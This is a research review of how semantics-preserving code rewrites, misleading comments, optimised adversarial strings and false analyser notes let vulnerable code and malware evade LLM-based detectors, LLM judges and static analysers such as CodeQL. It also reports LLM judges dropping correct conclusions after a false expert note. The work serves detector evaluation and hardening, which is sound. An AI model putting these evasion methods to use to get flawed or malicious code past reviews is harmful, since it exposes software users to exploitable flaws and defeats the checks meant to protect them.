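These models may have learned the wrong thing because researchers trained them on mislabeled data. Most datasets label the old version of a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it, but a fix often changes functions that had nothing wrong with them. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a fix to the compression library zstd that changed four functions. The dataset BigVul labels all four as vulnerable, but only one contained the flaw. The programmers had only added debugging messages to the other three.

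Zhang and Chen had an AI agent check all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. For each function, the agent tried to build the unrepaired program, trigger the flaw and compare the result with the repaired program's. It confirmed 57.2% of the labels, rejected 19.0% and could not settle the rest. Two reviewers who did not know the agent's decisions examined a sample of 581 functions and agreed with at least 90% of the decisions in every group.

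Wrong labels also distort the scores. Zhang and Chen tested five existing detectors, three graph models and two transformers, against the corrected labels. F1 fell for all five on both BigVul and DiverseVul, so some of their earlier success evidently came from reproducing labeling mistakes. Retraining with the corrected labels then raised F1 for four of the five on each dataset.

Label errors still cannot explain all the failures. A verdict that changes after a semantics-preserving rewrite is inconsistent whether or not the label is correct. Labels do matter for patched pairs, because a detector cannot find a difference in danger between two harmless functions. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of Devign's supposedly vulnerable functions by hand and found a real vulnerability in 68. Suppose that 68% of the pairs also contain a real vulnerability and the other 32% contain two harmless versions.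 A perfect detector would get both functions right in the first group. In the second, it would call both functions harmless, and one of those verdicts would be marked wrong. It would score 0.68 + 0.32/2 = 84%. A later and harsher audit, which Zhang and Chen cite, found real vulnerabilities in only 47 of 100 Devign functions, which would lower the perfect detector's score to 73.5%. Both scores are far above the 43.4% that the trained models achieved.

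Correct labels would also leave many cues in place. PrimeVul has stricter labelling rules than earlier datasets, yet it has the strongest link between length and vulnerability of the four datasets that Bian and colleagues compared. Functions in its longest group are 34 times as likely to be vulnerable as those in its shortest group, compared with about 6 times in BigVul. Part of this link is probably real, because a longer function offers more places to make a mistake. A detector that uses length is then relying on a true statistical pattern, but that pattern doesn't show whether a particular function contains a flaw.

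Another difficulty is that whether a function is dangerous often depends on code outside it, for example on whether its callers have already checked the input. The audit that Zhang and Chen cite also examined BigVul and DiverseVul, and found 104 truly vulnerable functions among 200. The auditors could not establish the vulnerability in any of the 104 from the function's own code alone. A detector that reads one function at a time lacks the outside code needed to decide such cases, so even with perfect labels it would have to rely on features that tend to accompany the flaw.

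## Do large language models judge rewritten code more reliably?

The detectors in the previous section learned from labelled functions and relied on whatever features happened to correlate with the labels. A general-purpose language model prompted for a verdict does not depend on one set of labels. It was trained on far more code and can work through a function step by step before answering, so one might expect rewriting to affect it less.

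A direct comparison gives this expectation little support. *SoK* tested Llama 4, Qwen3, o3, Claude 4, GPT-4o and Gemini on superficially rewritten C and C++ functions, alongside UniXcoder, one of the small transformers from the previous section. GPT-4o's accuracy changed least, by an average of about 4.4% of its original value, but UniXcoder came second at about 6.1%, ahead of the other five large language models. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) tested 22 models on another benchmark and found that renaming alone lowered most of their scores.

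### Code as text

A compiler discards comments and treats names as arbitrary labels. A language model receives the names, comments, layout and working code as one sequence of tokens, together with the instructions in its prompt, and any of these tokens can affect the answer. In the simplest case the answer is a single word, and the model calls a function *c* harmless if

log *p*(harmless | *c*) > log *p*(vulnerable | *c*).

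This comparison does not separate evidence about what the code does from text that tends to accompany harmless code. An edit changes the verdict if it moves the difference past zero, whether or not it affects the program. If the model flagged the function by a narrow margin, a small shift is enough to reverse the verdict.

Names and comments are mostly accurate in ordinary code, so a model that uses them as evidence will usually do better. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a variable called `isAdmin`, whose name hints at what the value is for. But anyone can change names and comments without changing the program's behaviour.

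### Six models and five variants of edit

Sun and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how far such changes can go. They took 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, BigVul and DiverseVul and asked six language models to label them. One model, CodeAstra, has 7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned by its developer to detect vulnerabilities. The test used four kinds of edits: new names, added comments, added text that the compiler discards (in two variants) and added code that never runs.

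Each edit carried a short string of text. The researchers optimised these strings on a separate model with 14 billion parameters, using only ten functions, and then applied them unchanged to all six detectors. They counted an answer in the wrong format as a failed evasion. The table gives the results in percent. The false-positive rate is for 500 harmless functions before any rewriting, and the last column is for an adversary who uses whichever edit works on each function.

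| Detector | Recall before | False-positive rate | Complete resistance | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 | 16.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22.4 | 11.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| CodeAstra | 69.1 | 70.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 99.0 | not measured | 12.3 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 36.2 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 54.4 | 56.0 | 41.2 |

For five of the six detectors, at least one of the five edits hid 87% or more of the vulnerabilities that the detector had found. GPT-5-mini did much better, with a complete resistance of 56%, but it also flagged 54% of the harmless functions. A model that flags code readily may keep its verdict after an edit that would change the verdict of a model that flags less. A project that used GPT-5-mini as a merge gate would also block about half of its harmless functions.

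Readiness to flag cannot be the whole explanation, however. CodeAstra flagged even more of the harmless functions, 70%, and its complete resistance was only 5%. GPT-5-mini therefore seems to be less sensitive to these edits in its own right. Even so, after rewriting it flagged 41% of the vulnerable functions, a smaller share than it had flagged among untouched harmless ones. (The comparison is rough, since the same edits would probably have cleared some of the harmless functions too.)

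Complete resistance also depends heavily on which edits a tester tries. For StarCoder2, four of the five variants had evasion rates of 4% or less, while the fifth had 87%. Without the fifth variant, StarCoder2's complete resistance would have been at least 93% instead of 12%.

### What optimisation and access add

GPT-4o was the steadiest model in *SoK* but lost 87% of its detections here. Part of the gap may come from the measures, since *SoK* reported changes in overall accuracy rather than lost detections. The edits also differ, since *SoK* did not use strings optimised in this way. In the comparison described earlier, optimisation raised the evasion rate of text in comments from 13.2% to 91.5%.

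For renaming, the benefit depended heavily on access to the detector. Random new names had evasion rates of 7% to 30%, depending on the model. Names optimised on another model did no better overall, at 1% to 35%. With Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, Sun and colleagues could compare several levels of access:

| Where the new names were optimised | Evasion rate against the 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
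| Related model with 0.5 billion parameters | 6.9% |
| Related model with 1.5 billion parameters | 6.4% |
| Related model with 14 billion parameters | 26.9% |
| The 32-billion-parameter model itself | 92.6% |

Keeping a model's internals private therefore helped a good deal against this family of edits, although the other families often worked without access. The researchers could not optimise edits directly on GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, which are available only as online services. When they tried names optimised on the 32-billion-parameter model against GPT-5-mini, the evasion rate rose only from 10.6% to 13.4%. This suggests that GPT-5-mini's resistance was not only due to the edits being prepared on too weak a model. But the 56% figure covers only edits optimised on other models, and direct access might lower it.

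Most of these rates come from a single optimisation run. When Sun and colleagues repeated the renaming experiment on three models with different sets of ten functions, the evasion rates had standard deviations of 7 to 11 percentage points. Small differences between detectors may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5-mini and the rest is much too large for that.

Sun and colleagues compiled only a subset of the rewritten functions and did not prove that any behaved the same as the originals at run time. The edits are unlikely to have changed behaviour often, because most add only text that the compiler ignores or code that never runs. Label errors are probably more common, since 2,000 of the functions came from BigVul and DiverseVul. If a function was harmless all along, the model's second verdict was correct, but the change still shows that wording influenced the model.

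The setting also favoured the adversary. The detector read one function at a time under one fixed prompt. No conventional analyser checked its verdict, and no human reviewer could question the odd-looking names.

### Rewrites that improve detection

Rewriting does not always hide a flaw. Li, Li and colleagues applied 19 kinds of rewrite to vulnerable programs in Solidity (a language for blockchain programs), C, C++ and Python. They tested 15 language models and two coding agents, GitHub Copilot and Codex. They used a four-level score rather than a yes-or-no verdict, taking into account whether the model also named the right type and location of the flaw.

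Scores often fell, and they fell most when a rewrite replaced the program's entire control flow or mixed in a second programming language. But some rewrites raised scores, which Li and colleagues attribute to the removal of misleading surface cues. This fits the account above, because a reassuring name or comment in the original can keep a model from reaching the correct verdict. The coding agents found more flaws than the models did alone, but rewriting also raised some of their scores and lowered others.

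Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters gave markedly unstable judgments. Larger models were steadier, but the gains shrank as size increased. Models trained to reason at length did better on the original code, but their judgments changed more after the code was rewritten. This may be partly because a model that finds more flaws in the original code has more that it could miss in the rewritten version.

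These rewrites were not fitted to a particular detector. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Shield broken*, studied an adversary who can see a detector's verdicts but not its confidence or its internals, which is roughly the position of anyone who submits code to an automated gate. Their tests included GPT-5 nano, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The best-known result, a success rate of 49.0%, is for LineVul, a trained classifier like those in the previous section, so it is little evidence about the newer models. Against LineVul, the rate was two and a half times that of one earlier label-only method and more than three times that of another. Hiding a detector's confidence scores therefore protects it less than results from the earlier methods had suggested.

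### Judges of correctness

Language models also judge whether code correctly solves a task, and similar changes affect their verdicts. For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. They removed all comments, had six models judge the solutions, and repeated the test after adding a comment, changing the variable names or inserting a function that the program never calls.

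GPT-4o marked 63.1% of the wrong Python solutions as wrong when the code was unchanged, 55.4% when the variables had random 24-letter names, and 51.0% when a comment stated that the code was correct. The same two changes lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figure for wrong C++ solutions from 79.3% to 66.7% and 63.5%, respectively. Comments could also make a judge too strict. When a comment misdescribed the task, GPT-4o accepted 59.8% of the correct Java solutions, down from 86.5%.

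Claims of authority had less effect. A comment implying that an expert had written the code moved GPT-4o's figures by at most 4.3 percentage points in C++, Python, Java or JavaScript. A comment implying that a beginner had written it moved them by up to 7.9 points. Asking the judges to write test cases before scoring did not remove the biases.

Cues in the prompt can have the same effect when the code is unchanged. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two pieces of code and added cues such as an appeal to authority or irrelevant text. Accuracy often rose when a cue favoured the better candidate and could fall sharply when it favoured the worse one. Irrelevant text reduced one GPT-based judge's accuracy on generated tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

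Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found similar effects on security verdicts. They gave eight models identical code but varied the stated author, the wording of the task or the verdict of an earlier scan. These cues affected all eight models. The wording of the task had the largest effect and the stated author the smallest. Recall and the false-positive rate moved by nearly equal amounts, so the cues made the models more or less likely to flag code but no better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code. In several cases a model changed its verdict to "vulnerable" but could not identify the actual flaw.

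Specific claims about the code affect models less evenly than general cues do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave eleven model configurations notes that appeared to come from a static analyser. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, which lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. Others falsely stated that an existing check was missing, but these never significantly lowered accuracy. The models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it, but accepted the reassuring notes without looking, so false reassurance could help someone hide a flaw.

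The evidence is less clear on whether false reassurance works as well in a code comment. Liu and Gao describe one study, ALIBI, in which invented safety claims in comments evaded language-model detectors, and another, by Thornton, in which adversarial comments had no significant effect on frontier models. Thornton's benchmark had only 100 samples, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

A judge that can use tools to check a claim can still accept a false one. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files after an AI agent had finished a task. A single false note, attributed to an expert who had already reviewed the work, overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In 67% to 75% of these reversals by the two Claude models, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion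 before changing its verdict to match the note. On four of the five sets of tasks, it was easier to make the judges reject good work than accept bad work. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair bugs in real software, where it was easier to make the judges accept a failed repair.

### Models from the second half of 2026

Most of the models above are old by late-2026 standards. Newer ones are far better at finding vulnerabilities, but on the evidence so far, they are not correspondingly harder to sway. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how often irrelevant cues changed the verdicts of general-purpose judges, after allowing for chance. The median for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, was 9.7 verdicts in 100, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. These were general judging tasks, not security reviews.

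Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, tested current models on rewritten code. They wanted developers to be able to rewrite a program before release so that attackers' AI agents would find fewer of its flaws. They used 40 real applications, averaging about 37,000 lines, each with one known vulnerability. The agents could search the whole program and run parts of it. The researchers had developed the rewrites on other programs, using feedback from an agent that ran GLM-5.3, and applied them without regard to where the flaw was. Recall is the share of the 40 known flaws that an agent found, while precision is calculated over everything it reported.

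| Agent and model | Recall, original | Recall, rewritten | Precision, original | Precision, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 45.0% | 78.0% | 49.3% |
| OpenAnt, GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.5% | 35.0% | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| ZCode, GLM-5.3 | 70.0% | 27.5% | 38.0% | 32.3% |
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.5% | 30.0% | 82.5% | 58.8% |

Every agent missed more than half of the flaws it had found in the original code. Precision also fell, so the agents had not simply become more reluctant to report problems. The rewrites are unlikely to have broken the applications, which passed all 10,062 of their projects' tests and remained vulnerable to all 40 known exploits. A conventional obfuscation tool also reduced recall, to about 50%, but it made more than a tenth of the tests fail and stopped three of the exploits from working. Generic rewriting by a language model, without the earlier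 search for effective edits, gave no protection against the agents.

Memorisation may account for part of the drop. Tian and colleagues tried to use only vulnerabilities disclosed after the models' release, but the earliest had been public since April 2026, before GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came out. Some of the flaws could therefore have been in the models' training data, which would make them easier to detect in the original code than in the rewritten code.

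In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of producing an input that crashed the vulnerable version of a C or C++ project but not the repaired one. They collected 21 kinds of edit that programmers commonly make, applied them to the projects, and checked each result with the project's tests and an input known to trigger the flaw. Across six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the edits lowered the average success rate from 32.8% to 20.4%.

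GPT-5.6 Sol, the most successful of the six on the original code, fell from 63.3% to 36.8%. Quadrupling its budget still left a gap of about 20 points on the rewrites that affected it most. More reasoning raised its success rate on the original code from 20.0% to 63.3%, but no level of reasoning brought it above about 33% on the rewritten code. In the failed runs the researchers examined, the agent usually submitted an input that did not work while it still had budget left.

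The effect Zhu and colleagues measured is probably exaggerated, because they kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code. If success depends partly on the exact form of a program, this selects originals that happen to suit the model, and almost any change would make the task harder. In a test on only four tasks, edits in the opposite direction also lowered success, as expected if the originals were unusually favourable. A few edits helped the weaker combinations, for example raising Claude Opus 5's success rate from 26.7% to 30.0%. But the reported rates mostly move in steps of about 3.3 points, which suggests around 30 runs per condition, so that gain may be one extra success.

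Both studies measure whether an agent can find a flaw in a large project, a different task from giving a yes-or-no verdict on one function. They also leave out some of the strongest models. For instance, Zhu and colleagues excluded Anthropic's Claude Mythos because few people have access to it. Neither study used text optimised against a verdict, so the public evidence does not yet show how models of this generation would do on Sun and colleagues' test.

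## Do rule-based static analysers keep their alerts when code is rewritten?

A rule-based analyser checks code against written rules, so names and comments should affect it much less than they affected language models. But a rewrite can still hide a flaw by expressing the same behaviour in a form the rules don't cover. The best evidence on how often this happens concerns taint tracking, the technique behind many of CodeQL's security alerts.

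### How taint tracking loses a flow

In taint tracking, the source is where untrusted data enters the program, and the sink is the dangerous operation it might reach. Suppose a web server receives a file name from a visitor, appends it to a folder name and opens the resulting file. The visitor's request is the source, and the call that opens the file is the sink. If nothing in between checks the name, a visitor may be able to open files outside the folder, a flaw called path traversal. The analyser marks the name as tainted, then the full path because it contains the name, and raises an alert when the path reaches the sink. If the data first passes through a check that makes it safe, the analyser stops tracking it there.

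The analyser can work out each step within the project's own code directly. But programs also call functions from the standard library and from other people's packages. The analyser may not have the code of those functions, and analysing all of it would take too long, so it relies on summaries of how each function passes taint from its inputs to its outputs. People write many of these summaries by hand, but GitHub's documentation for CodeQL also describes machine-generated ones, which a manual entry can override.

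The analyser assumes that a call without a summary passes on no taint, so it reports a flow only if it can account for every step from source to sink. Assuming that every unknown call passes on taint would catch more flaws but also raise more false alarms.

A summary can also be incomplete. For example, a library function might read an order form and return the customer's name, address and message, while its summary mentions only the name and address. If a program then puts the message into a database command, the analyser does not treat it as tainted, even though the customer's text reaches the database when the program runs.

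### Rewriting 172 real flows

In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu measured how often rewriting JavaScript code makes CodeQL stop reporting a flow. They used a public dataset of real vulnerabilities in npm packages, in which people had marked the source and sink of each flaw. Most were path traversal or command injection, where an attacker's input becomes part of a command that the server runs. Of the 259 marked pairs, 173 matched a flow that CodeQL reported. The researchers dropped one because its code was not human-readable, leaving 172.

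Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the code. It received what CodeQL shows any user (the source, the sink and the path between them) and the functions along that path, but not CodeQL's rules or summaries. It had to change one function so that the flaw remained, the alert disappeared and the edit looked like routine maintenance. It made three attempts at each flow, each without the results of the others, which produced 514 valid attempts.

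One author checked all 514 attempts by hand to rule out edits that had fixed the flaw or broken the program, and a second re-checked every apparent success and a random tenth of the rest. For each success, the researchers restored only the piece of code whose change they thought had hidden the alert, and the alert came back every time. They confirmed that untrusted data still reached the sink, but did not build working attacks to test whether an attacker could exploit it in practice.

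CodeQL lost the alert in 70 attempts, which covered 45 of the 172 flows, a combined evasion rate of 26.2% (95% confidence interval 20.2% to 33.2%). The other 73.8% of flows kept their alerts in every attempt. In 63 of the 70 successful evasions, CodeQL raised no other alert of the same type for the rewritten function. In the other seven it did, so a reviewer would still have had a warning.

As a control, Cao and colleagues also asked the same model to make the same functions more readable, without mentioning the vulnerability or the alert. None of its 516 attempts silenced CodeQL, so such edits probably silence it on fewer than about 2% of flows. They changed a median of 14 lines, compared with 3 for the edits that did silence CodeQL, so the amount of change does not explain the difference.

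The control is good evidence that ordinary refactoring seldom disturbs this kind of analysis. The cause of the losses in the main test is less clear, because the model there was shown the alert and was also told to remove it while keeping the flaw. The control also produced less varied rewrites, since its three attempts at a function usually gave much the same refactoring. Cao and colleagues relate their result to developers and repair tools that take a clean re-scan as proof of a fix, but they did not measure how often an honest attempt at a fix leaves the flaw in place.

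It is also unknown whether the successful edits would get past a human reviewer. The authors themselves judged that the edits looked natural, and they knew which ones had stopped CodeQL from raising an alert.

### Some flows are much easier to lose than others

The success rate for a single attempt was 70/514, or 13.6%. If every flow were equally easy to lose and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of three would succeed would be

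1 − (1 − 0.136)³ ≈ 0.355.

Three attempts should then have silenced about 35% of flows, but they silenced only 26%, so the successes must have clustered on particular flows. The study's reported rates for one, two and three attempts are enough to calculate how many flows fell into each group.

| Successful attempts out of three | Flows expected if all were equally easy | Flows observed |
|---|---|---|
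| 0 | 110.9 | 127 |
| 1 | 52.4 | 26 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 6 |

Six flows were lost on every attempt, where equal difficulty would predict fewer than one. More flows than expected also survived all three attempts.

The type of vulnerability is part of the explanation. Attempts succeeded 16.9% of the time for path traversal and 8.9% for command injection. But flows of the same type also differed in difficulty. In the largest category, which contained 91 path-traversal flows, 17.3% of single attempts succeeded. If those flows had been equally difficult, 43% of them would have been lost after three attempts, but only 33% were.

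If a more persistent adversary made ten attempts, applying the 13.6% rate to each would predict that CodeQL loses 77% of flows. The real figure would probably be lower, because the remaining flows are the harder ones. But the share of flows lost was still rising at the third attempt, so 26% is not a ceiling for this model, and an adversary who studied CodeQL's summaries might do better.

### Seven gaps behind seventy lost alerts

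Cao and colleagues traced the 70 successful rewrites to seven gaps in CodeQL's analysis, one of which accounted for 43 of them. Most of the rewrites, 64 in all, relied on gaps in how CodeQL models functions it already covers, as in the order-form example. Only three used a function without a summary, and the other three exposed limits in the core analysis.

CodeQL kept its alert in all but one of 189 attempts to silence it with changes that stayed within the language itself. In these attempts, the model mainly passed the data through extra variables or data structures. The successful rewrites exploited weaknesses CodeQL already had. It would have missed the same flaw if the programmer had written the code that way from the start.

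Running a second analyser recovers only some of the alerts lost to rewriting. Cao and colleagues ran two other tools on the same rewritten code. ODGen, like CodeQL, follows data through the program, but a different team built it on a different design. Of the vulnerabilities ODGen had originally found, it missed 74% (32 of 43) after rewrites that had removed CodeQL's alert, compared with 24% after rewrites that had not. The other tool, njsscan, matches suspicious patterns without following data. It missed 58% and 48% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

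Thirty of the silencing rewrites involved vulnerabilities that all three tools had originally detected, and 16 of these (53%) escaped all three. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. Nearly all the evidence concerns path traversal, and 31 of ODGen's 32 misses followed one general type of rewrite. The result therefore shows that two independently built analysers share an important weakness, but not that they usually fail on the same code.

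### Testing analysers with equivalent programs

Researchers also use equivalent programs to find faults that an analyser's developers can then repair. *StaAgent* (Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined 700 rules in five Java analysers. Language models wrote small programs that broke the rules, then produced equivalent versions through simple edits such as renaming a variable or adding code that never runs. The study found 43 faults in which an analyser flagged the original program but missed an equivalent one, and 21 more in which it missed both.

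Some rules fail even after trivial edits, despite CodeQL's good record with ordinary refactoring. Not all of these were security rules, since the set also covered correctness and performance. The automatic part of the test was also unreliable by itself. With one language model, it reported 35 inconsistencies in the analyser SpotBugs, but the researchers confirmed only five.

*Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* reports a larger test of six analysers. Of 88,453 rewritten programs, 2,922 exposed an error. These errors came from only 46 distinct faults, of which 27 caused missed flaws, 15 false alarms and four crashes. Finding usable rewrites took most of the work. A language model proposed 163 kinds, but only 31 passed the checks.

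Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) also used equivalent programs in *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing*. In addition, they repaired the flaw in a program or added another to test whether verdicts change when they should. They found 66 faults in six analysers for Java and Rust. Equivalent programs exposed 31, repaired programs 19 and programs with an added flaw 16. In one case, the Rust analyser LockBud kept warning about a memory error after the repair had removed it.

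These counts show that widely used tools have faults, but they are weak evidence of how often those faults matter. The researchers were looking for failures, and they started mainly from small programs in the analysers' own test suites and documentation. A fault that appears in hundreds of generated programs may be rare in real projects.

### How much the alerts are worth before any rewriting

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari measured how many flaws CodeQL and Semgrep flag in the first place. They used 1,080 Python samples that GPT-4o wrote, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task targeted one type of weakness, and a reviewer checked every sample for it. A second reviewer independently checked 108 samples and agreed closely with the first. The reviewers found the targeted weakness in 39% of the samples.

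| Analyser | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both flag the sample | 30% | 76% |

CodeQL missed about two-thirds of the vulnerable samples without any rewriting. To see how this compares with the effect of rewriting, suppose that the 26.2% evasion rate also applied to this code. CodeQL's recall would fall from 34% to 25%, a much smaller loss than the 66% it had missed already. (The two figures come from different languages and kinds of flaw, so this is only an illustration.)

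The labels covered only the weakness that each task targeted, so a sample labelled secure may contain another flaw. CodeQL's reported recall and precision also imply an accuracy of roughly 68%, but Firouzi and Ghafari report 61%. Either figure is modest, since a tool that marked every sample secure would have been right 61% of the time.

Newer releases do not clearly solve the problem. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran three releases each of CodeQL and Infer, and one version of Semgrep, on 20,000 vulnerable and fixed versions of C and C++ code. Later CodeQL releases flagged more of the vulnerable versions, but their false-positive rate rose almost as much. For every tool, a random vulnerable version ranked above a random fixed one by number of alerts only about 50% to 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

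This is a coarse measure, because Tang and colleagues counted any security alert in the files that the fix had changed, whether or not it concerned the known flaw. The same problem can mislead anyone who compares alerts before and after a rewrite. In the web server software HAProxy, one CodeQL release raised an alert on both the vulnerable and the fixed code, because the alert concerned a check that the fix had not changed. If a rewrite had removed that alert, a test that didn't check which flaw the alert concerned would have counted the rewrite as a successful evasion, even though CodeQL had never found the known flaw. Cao and colleagues avoided this by matching each alert to the known source and sink.

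### Repairing a rule and retraining a model

When a rule-based analyser loses an alert, its developers can often find the exact step that failed and correct it. GitHub's *Customizing Library Models for JavaScript* describes how users can add sources, sinks and summaries to CodeQL through a data file. A corrected summary of a function applies wherever a program uses that function as the summary describes, regardless of the names or comments around the call.

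Developers do make such repairs. In *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2024) collected 350 past errors that the developers of three Java analysers had confirmed and fixed, including 80 missed flaws. More than a quarter of the 350 arose because the analyser did not handle some language feature or library. They then used equivalent programs to find 14 new errors, nine of which developers had fixed by the time the study appeared. Language models may speed up this work. *ARQ* (2026) uses a model to write programs that expose failures in a CodeQL query, runs them to confirm that the vulnerability is real, and then refines the query.

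A trained detector can't be repaired in one place, because its sensitivity to length, names or layout is spread across its learned weights. Retraining it can also change its predictions on unrelated code. When Risse and Böhme trained detectors on one type of rewrite, the detectors recovered most of their lost performance on that type but did not improve on others.

Repairing rules has drawbacks. An omission from a summary may be a deliberate choice to limit false alarms, and a repair that covers only one way of writing an operation leaves equivalent ways uncovered. Updates can also cause an analyser to miss vulnerabilities it used to detect. Tang and colleagues cite a study by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues that ran 114 versions of CodeQL on 3,993 publicly known vulnerabilities and found 21 that CodeQL had detected but then missed after a version change.

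All 70 silencing rewrites still worked on CodeQL 2.27.3, the current release when Cao and colleagues wrote their paper, so routine maintenance had not closed any of the seven gaps. Zhang and colleagues reported 66 faults to developers, and their tool-by-tool breakdown lists 12 as fixed, 24 as confirmed and 30 as pending (their abstract gives 32 confirmed or fixed, rather than 36).

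## What happens to malware detectors when malicious code is rewritten?

An analyser such as CodeQL looks for mistakes, like letting untrusted input reach a dangerous operation, and whether a program has one depends on its code. Malware may contain no mistakes. It counts as malicious because of its author's purpose and its effect on whoever runs it, and harmless programs often perform the same operations for other reasons.

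*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two packages from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. One, gen_wrappers, fetches images from a program on the same computer and converts them to text. The other, gmgeoip, copies a list of the computer's user accounts, converts it to text in the same way and sends it to an outside server. Three scanners flagged gen_wrappers as malicious, although it is harmless. A scanner that only checks which functions a program calls will miss the differences in what the two packages read and where they send it.

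Most vulnerable code comes from programmers who don't know about the flaw and have no reason to hide it, but malware authors want scanners to miss their programs. They can often try out several versions before releasing one, and need only one to get through. They can also change what a program does, as long as it still has its harmful effect. Christodorescu and Jha allowed for this by letting their rewritten viruses do more than the originals.

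Heavy rewriting may also make a program look more suspicious, because ordinary programmers seldom obfuscate their scripts. A scanner that flags anything unusual would keep its recall on rewritten malware, so a test also needs rewritten harmless samples to measure false positives.

### The rewritten program has to work

Many malware detectors reduce a program to features, which are measurements such as the number of times it calls a network function. A researcher can easily test such a detector by changing these measurements without changing the program, but the new measurements may not describe any program that could exist. For example, a researcher could take a program that steals passwords and set its count of network calls to zero. The detector may now classify it as safe, but a program that sends nothing can't deliver the passwords to the thief. A real malware author might find a way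 to send them that the detector doesn't count, but the researcher would need a working program to confirm this.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) contrasts malware detection with image recognition, where researchers usually alter the input directly. Changes to a photograph must be small so that it still looks the same to a person. But victims don't inspect a program's bytes, so a malware author can change them as much as they like as long as the program still does its job.

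*Phantomware* (2026) expresses the requirement formally. Let *V*(*m*) be the set of all working variants of a malicious program *m*, and let *D*(*x*) be 1 if the detector flags *x* and 0 if it passes it. The variants that evade the detector are

*E*(*m*) = {*m*′ ∈ *V*(*m*) : *D*(*m*′) = 0}.

The detector may flag every working variant, in which case no amount of searching will find one that evades it. This argument doesn't show that any real detector is that thorough, but it does show why a test has to exclude broken programs, which lie outside *V*(*m*).

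Rewriting malware often breaks it. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier studies of Android apps had overstated evasion rates, because many altered apps broke and the usual checks confirmed only that an app would install and start. *LLMalMorph* (2025) used a language model to modify the source code of ten Windows malware programs. Depending on the program, 20% to 86% of the variants that evaded antivirus engines still worked.

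### Malicious scripts

In December 2024, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*, an early test that used a language model. The group had the model rewrite a few hundred malicious JavaScript samples in several steps, guided by the score from the company's own classifier. After each step, a separate tool simulated the ways the script could run, and the researchers discarded any version that behaved differently from the original. The rewriting changed the classifier's verdict from malicious to harmless for 88% of the scripts.

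Checking the rewritten code's behaviour gives stronger evidence than only parsing or compiling it, although a simulation can miss some of what a script does. The 88% applies to an adversary who can see the score of a single classifier that reads code without running it. Unit 42 gave no figures for rewritten harmless scripts, so the experiment doesn't show how readily the classifier flagged code in general. The company has since retrained the classifier.

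Unit 42 also compared the model's rewrites with the output of a popular obfuscation tool, which scrambles code automatically. Defenders can recognise such a tool because it always changes code in the same ways. The model's versions looked more like ordinary code, and the randomness of their text was much closer to that of the original scripts. A scanner that detects disguised code by its strange appearance would therefore be less effective against a language model's rewrites.

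### Compiled code

Language models can also read programs in a compiler's intermediate form, which lies between source code and the instructions a processor runs. Böke and Torka (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, used a compiler tool to rewrite 40 C functions in this form and asked three models whether each was secure. Half of the functions were labeled "vulnerable" and half "safe". The researchers asked each question three times and took the majority answer.

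| Model | Recall before | Recall after | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 85% | 80% | 25% | 75% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 75% | 80% | 40% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 90% | 40% | 70% |

In Böke and Torka's figures, recall rose for two of the three models after the code was rewritten and fell by one function for the third, although their abstract reports that recall dropped significantly. Performance worsened because of false alarms. After rewriting, ChatGPT-4o flagged 16 of the 20 vulnerable functions and 15 of the 20 safe ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

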